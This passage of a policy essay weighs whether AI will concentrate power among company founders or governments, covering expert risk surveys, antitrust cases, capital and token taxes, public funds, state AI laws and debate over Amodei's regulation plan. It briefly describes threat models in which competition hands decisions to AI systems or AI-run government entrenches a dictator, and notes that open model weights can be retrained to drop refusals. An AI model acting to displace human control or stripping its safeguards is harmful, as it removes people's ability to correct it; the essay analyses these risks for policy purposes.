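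*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long pause, whether from technical limits or regulation, would give people time to notice what they had handed over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that people can delegate decisions without losing power. A city that lets AI run its buses has lost little if the council can read the contract, change the rules and hire another supplier.

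### What the two theses add

The amplification thesis fits most naturally with the slow route, in which power can become extreme without anyone wanting that outcome. Companies pursue profit, governments pursue revenue and security, and the richest owners gain influence as other people's work loses value.

If the utopian-project thesis is right, some founders might think that control by one group is justified. 80,000 Hours lists arguments they could use: a company without competitors would have no commercial pressure to neglect safety, a single dominant country would face no great-power war, and fewer people could misuse dangerous technology. A founder who expected human extinction otherwise might find these arguments decisive. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks, and that trying to become the sole power would push rivals to take more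 risks.

Of the founders' published plans, Amodei's coalition of democracies comes closest to this reasoning, but it would give the decisive advantage to a group of governments, not to a company. Even a well-meaning ruler would leave everyone else without a say and might make mistakes that nobody could correct. 80,000 Hours illustrates this risk by asking readers to imagine that the Victorians' moral blind spots had become permanent policy.

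The dangers depend on the two theses to different degrees:

| Danger | Does it need the amplification thesis? | Does it need the utopian-project thesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments serve AI companies because the companies pay most of the taxes | Yes | No |
| A founder takes control in order to save humanity | No | Yes |
| A company gives up income for years to outgrow the world | Partly, since it needs a large lead in wealth | Probably, since the sacrifice may never pay |
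| A head of state uses obedient AI to stay in office | No | No |
| Competition gradually hands decisions to AI systems | No | No |

A head of state needs only ordinary ambition to refuse to leave office. A gradual handover to AI systems goes against the amplification thesis, because rich people, like everyone else, could eventually lose control of their wealth. The thesis might correctly describe the next ten years and still be wrong about who holds power afterwards.

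A race to claim resources in space could both amplify existing inequality and serve a utopian project. 80,000 Hours suggests that the leader in AI might reach those resources first and keep them, though it is very unsure whether anyone could defend such a claim. A profit-seeker would probably want a return sooner, but someone who already wanted to settle other planets, as Musk does, would have a reason to try anyway.

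### Whether institutions can keep up

Kapoor and colleagues think that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI's capabilities, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital can't use a new drug until trials are finished, however quickly AI designed it. Such delays would give courts, legislatures and regulators more time to respond than they would have in the most dramatic scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI almost as a separate species. Their view therefore challenges both the founders' promises and the warnings about founders.

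Slow change protects people only if it also slows those who are gaining power. If AI companies automate their own work within a year while courts and regulators take ten years to automate theirs, the delay widens the gap in what they can do. Kapoor and colleagues regard today's institutions as a source of stability but say they need serious reform.

Sienicki and Sienicki object more generally that concentrated power alone doesn't establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Someone who predicts either outcome has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why elections, courts, competitors and protests all fail to correct it. Even decades of such failure wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible.

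80,000 Hours offers three reasons why extreme concentration of power might not be corrected. If machines do all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their force. A government run by AI could preserve a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. And a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. These reasons are serious, but they depend on automation already being almost complete, so they better explain why extreme concentration might last than how it would begin.

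Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed effective safety institutions, but note that this doesn't show whether AI's will arrive in time. Marciniak suggests a practical test that people can apply long before those institutions exist. Concentrated power is most harmful when the people it affects can't understand a decision, negotiate its terms, switch to another provider or have someone review it. A government that can't replace its AI supplier already meets one of these conditions, even if several suppliers exist.

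### How experts rank the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

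For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Power centralisation came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The top three risks (dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the four were nearly tied.

On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI's risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to 11%. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell further, from 17% to 7%. One expert said power centralisation might be so persistent because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it, and technical safeguards alone can't easily change that. When all the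 experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% covers more than the chance that a few people will take control of the world. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, which are closer to the amplification thesis than to a coup. A catastrophe could mean irreversible authoritarian rule, but it could also mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

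The experts may also have overestimated the danger. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Power centralisation was also among the risks the experts disagreed about most, because there are no past cases to use in estimating how often it happens.

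## What each diagnosis recommends

If technology companies mainly increase existing inequality, the obvious remedies are to reduce owners' earnings or share them more widely. If founders are pursuing their own plans, other people need the information and authority to stop them. Some proposals that help with one problem make the other worse.

### Breaking companies up or opening them up

A court that finds an illegal monopoly can order the company to sell part of its business, or leave it intact and require it to deal fairly with rivals. In recent American cases, judges have twice refused to break up Google, and Meta won its case.

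In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). A year after the ruling, Mehta banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's AI assistant Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. But he let it keep paying for default placement, partly because he expected AI companies to compete with it. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants an appeals court to reverse that decision. Both sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

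The other Google case concerned advertising on websites. Google owns both a tool that publishers use to sell advertising space and the exchange where advertisers bid for it. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in 2025 that Google had forced publishers to use the tool if they needed the exchange. In September 2026, she declined to make Google sell either. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the exchange must now send bids to competing tools, and Google must share data and stop favouring itself. The department calls this a significant victory. Vaheesan, whose institute filed a brief in favour of a breakup, thinks the judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. Google still profits if rivals' connections work badly, so somebody will have to keep checking them. A sale would have removed that incentive.

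The FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, accused Meta of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. By the time of the trial, the market had changed. The FTC lost in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta competes with YouTube and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). The agency was still trying to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

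Such cases are slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020 and is still arguing about the remedy. In *From Disruption to Regulation*, Hoffman and Malik propose a permanent federal technology agency and a cabinet secretary to oversee the industry. A permanent regulator could act faster, but a hostile president could weaken it. In April 2025, the Trump administration tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 1,700 employees. A cabinet secretary would also give the president more influence over technology companies.

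Even a breakup wouldn't immediately reduce anyone's wealth. If a company split in two, a founder who owned 13% of it would own 13% of each part, and any extra voting rights might carry over. John D. Rockefeller became richer after the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Antitrust reduces inequality more gradually, by lowering the rents that companies can collect. In AI, the best targets are probably cloud computing and chips, since competition among models is already strong. Marciniak thinks competition law is necessary but not sufficient. He would add rules that make it easier to switch providers, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and a right to have decisions reviewed.

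### The dispute over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, a global and highly progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage work and enterprise, and that reason would disappear if machines did both. They would tax capital itself and not just spending, because rich people could delay spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate, and because only redistributing capital spreads the power that comes with owning it.

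They accept that the tax would discourage saving, which would lower the growth rate itself in an economy that grows by building more machines. They think taxes on large inheritances would do less damage, because about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. The government could use the revenue to give every child some capital.

Albrecht objects that workers would pay for a capital tax as long as their labour still matters. Savers want a certain return after tax, and if they can't get it, they spend their money instead. Fewer machines get built, the remaining ones earn more, and wages fall.

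Suppose savers want 4% a year and machines lose 6% of their value each year, so a machine must earn 10% of its price annually. A 20% tax on the profit left after depreciation raises that to 11%. In a standard model with a capital share of 35% and an elasticity of substitution of 1, the capital stock eventually shrinks by 14% and wages fall by 5%. The tax raises about 3.0% of the original output, while workers lose about 3.3%, so they would be slightly poorer even if the government gave them all the revenue. Owners' income would fall by 14%, so the tax would still reduce inequality, but both groups would be poorer.

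Albrecht's argument is strongest for ordinary investment in the long run. Existing machines remain after a tax is introduced, so their owners pay at first. A tax on rent shouldn't discourage investment, because investors would have invested without the extra income. The dispute about whether platforms collect rent or ordinary profit therefore also matters for tax policy.

Founders' motives also affect who bears a tax on them. Albrecht assumes that savers stop saving when the return is too low, but someone saving to build a city on Mars may keep saving anyway. A tax on that person would fall mostly on their fortune and less on workers' wages.

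Capital can also move abroad, which Trammell and Patel consider the main practical obstacle. Suppose an investor has $1 billion in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new profits into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax after about eight years. If automation pushes the return to 100%, this takes about seven months. Factories that need no workers could go almost anywhere, and a tax haven that attracted enough of them might grow too powerful for other countries to punish.

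A worldwide agreement would prevent this, but countries have struggled with much smaller ones. In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, and the United States later got American multinationals exempted from its main parts. Albrecht adds that even a perfect agreement wouldn't stop people from saving less. Land can't move or shrink in response to a tax, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them can't raise more than that.

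Trammell and Patel also suggest helping small savers pool their money, making it easier for companies to go public, and requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. The spending rule would keep the most patient savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. But a founder could meet it by spending billions on a private mission, so it would do little to restrain a utopian project.

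### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on AI companies' token sales. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so Greece would receive revenue when someone living there paid to use an American model. A company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres.

The tax requires an accurate count of tokens, but companies could underreport them or hide the tokens that a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the count from outside. If that failed, companies would pay a standard amount based on typical use of the model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues admit that only this last method, the most intrusive, would currently work. A business that ran a free model on its own computers would escape all three methods, so they also suggest an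 international register of advanced chips. Some cloud providers own large stakes in AI developers, which makes their independence as tax inspectors questionable.

A more basic problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A person who paid for a chatbot at home would pay the tax, but an employer that replaced its call centre with AI would not. Irwin and colleagues want to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but exempting employers leaves the main form of that bias in place.

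They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation, because a more efficient model could do the same work with half the computation, which would halve the tax. But the tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so it would also halve if competition halved the price. A fixed tax per token would avoid this.

Who would pay the tax depends on competition. If AI companies earned a margin of only 1%, they would have to pass nearly all of a 10% tax on to their customers. The tax could fund public services, but it would take little from founders. It might also provoke retaliation, as when the United States threatened tariffs in response to European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that countries act in groups.

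They want governments to act before AI income makes those governments less dependent on their citizens. But a government that relied on token taxes would have a reason to protect the companies that paid them. Taxing many kinds of income and wealth, including land and inheritances, would reduce that risk.

### Public shares and public computers

A public investment fund can give everyone a share of AI profits without taxing each sale. If a fund owned 10% of companies that made $1 trillion a year and paid out all its income, each of 250 million American adults would receive $400. The payments would rise with profits, which is useful if AI moves income from workers to owners.

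The fund's effect depends heavily on how it gets its shares. If the government buys them at the market price, it pays for the growth that investors already expect, so it gains only if AI does better than that, and it takes on the risk of a crash. If companies must hand over new shares, as under Sam Altman's proposal, wealth moves directly from existing owners to the public.

A fund with voting shares could help restrain a founder, but it would also give whoever controlled the government a say in how AI companies behave. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with its board on most matters. Such an arrangement shares the profits but adds almost no check on management. An independent fund whose trustees served long terms could vote its shares with less political interference.

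Marciniak argues that universities need enough computing power to test companies' claims without relying on those companies for it. Free cloud credits help researchers, but may steer them towards work that suits the provider. Public computing can reduce this dependence. In 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies planned to spend that year. Public computers on this scale won't match what the leading developers have, but researchers need far less computing power to examine a model than to train one. They also need access to the model, which public money alone can't provide.

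### What state laws require

Outsiders can't challenge a decision they know nothing about, so most of the new American laws on advanced AI require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which makes it harder to keep the strongest systems secret.

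New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act*, a November article in The Paypers, puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $25 billion earns that much revenue in about 21 minutes. A similar Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

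AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws do not regulate ownership, so a founder with 85% of the votes can comply fully, and a cloud company can still buy a stake in every developer. Their effect also depends heavily on enforcement. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

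Whistleblower protection matters because employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. The company dropped this practice after journalists revealed it. A law against retaliation helps employees who want to speak, but those who share the founder's beliefs may not want to. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will be able to notice problems.

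### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would go much further. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The government could block training it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

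The wait would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If a new generation of models took six months to build, an extra 60 to 90 days would slow progress by a quarter to a third. If it took one month, the same wait would slow progress by two-thirds to three-quarters. These figures assume that other work stops during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller.

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to a December article in Axios, *AI leaders beg*. Capture means that regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. It can happen because large companies can more easily afford to comply with rules. A $10 million audit takes 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that earns $25 billion. Large companies also have the experts whom governments consult when writing the rules.

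In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks makes a more specific objection to an earlier Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October. The draft would count any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as a frontier model. By common estimates, GPT-4 passed that level in 2023, and as computing gets cheaper, more startups' models will too. A revenue threshold can protect small companies, but it would also exempt those with dangerous models.

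Safety advocates thought the same draft was too weak. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, an October article in The Next Web, the draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough".

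Amodei's November essay takes a stronger position. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says companies that obey it should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. These positions are also evidence against the charge of capture, because a company trying to use regulation to protect itself would want a single federal rulebook and protection from lawsuits. But a legislator should judge Anthropic by the next draft it circulates, since the October draft was weaker than the principles Amodei published a month later.

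Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators can accept a company's evidence without letting it write the law. They could also ask its competitors, employees and critics which parts of a draft law would help the company most.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that Amodei's plan doesn't slow AI down enough. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first. They disagree partly about how long the safety research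 will take, which nobody knows.

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) considers legislation more likely after January, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump could still veto it. States may act sooner. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill with its own "speed limits" on AI (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

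The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further than any of these plans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A November article in the libertarian magazine Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A ban would restrain both profit-seekers and believers. But it would apply only in the United States, and the new department would need enough power to inspect laboratories and stop their work.

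### Safety rules against dispersed power

If only a few approved companies are allowed to build or use the strongest models, an extremist will find it harder to get one, but so will a competitor, a university or a poor country. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download makes access easier for all of them. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and users can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

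Secrecy can also benefit the company that keeps a model to itself. If a developer delays release for safety reasons but uses the model for its own research, the public gets some protection while the developer gets further ahead. A rule against dangerous releases should therefore cover internal use too.

The benefit of restricting a model depends on how quickly others catch up. If free models match the leaders after about six months, restricting only the leading model delays the spread of its abilities by roughly that long. The delay could still be very valuable if hospitals, banks and software companies used it to fix weaknesses. Preventing the spread permanently would require restricting the followers too, including Chinese developers, and controlling chips much more closely.

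Companies can reduce the conflict by selling access to a dangerous model without releasing its weights. They can then watch for misuse while many people benefit, and give early access to independent researchers and people who defend computer systems. But this spreads the use of AI more than control over it, because the company can still cut off any customer. Open release remains the better way to disperse power when a model adds little to what a criminal could already do.

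The state's role involves a similar choice. A government that can stop a model immediately can prevent a disaster, but it can also use that power to punish a critic. The orders against Anthropic have already raised that worry. The leaked bill would require the government to prove imminent danger in court, which would protect companies from such abuse but might delay action until it is too late. A law could set public criteria, let a regulator stop a model for a limited time, such as 30 days, and require a court's approval for anything longer.

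### Remedies that work under both theses

Some remedies work whether a founder wants money or a new society, while others depend on the motive:

| Remedy | If the founder mainly wants profit | If the founder puts a mission first |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Work if they exceed the expected gain | May not change the decision |
| Rules that make switching easy | Reduce rents | Let customers leave if they dislike the plan |
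| A tax on AI use | Raises money, mostly from users | Hardly limits the founder |
| A wealth tax paid in voting shares | Spreads the gains | Also weakens the founder's control over time |
| A public fund without votes | Spreads the gains | Leaves the founder in control |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes dangerous cost-cutting | Exposes secret plans if some employees object |
| An outside authority that can stop a model | Prevents profitable but dangerous decisions | Prevents sincere but dangerous decisions |

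Under both theses, the strongest case is for an outside authority, if it publishes its rules and courts can overrule it. If the law applies to every developer, it also helps when competition matters more than anyone's beliefs, because a careful company no longer loses customers by waiting. But it does nothing to share the gains, and a safe model could still make its owners enormously rich. Making it easier for customers to switch providers and taxing economic rent and large inheritances would address that problem with less risk to wages than a general tax on capital.
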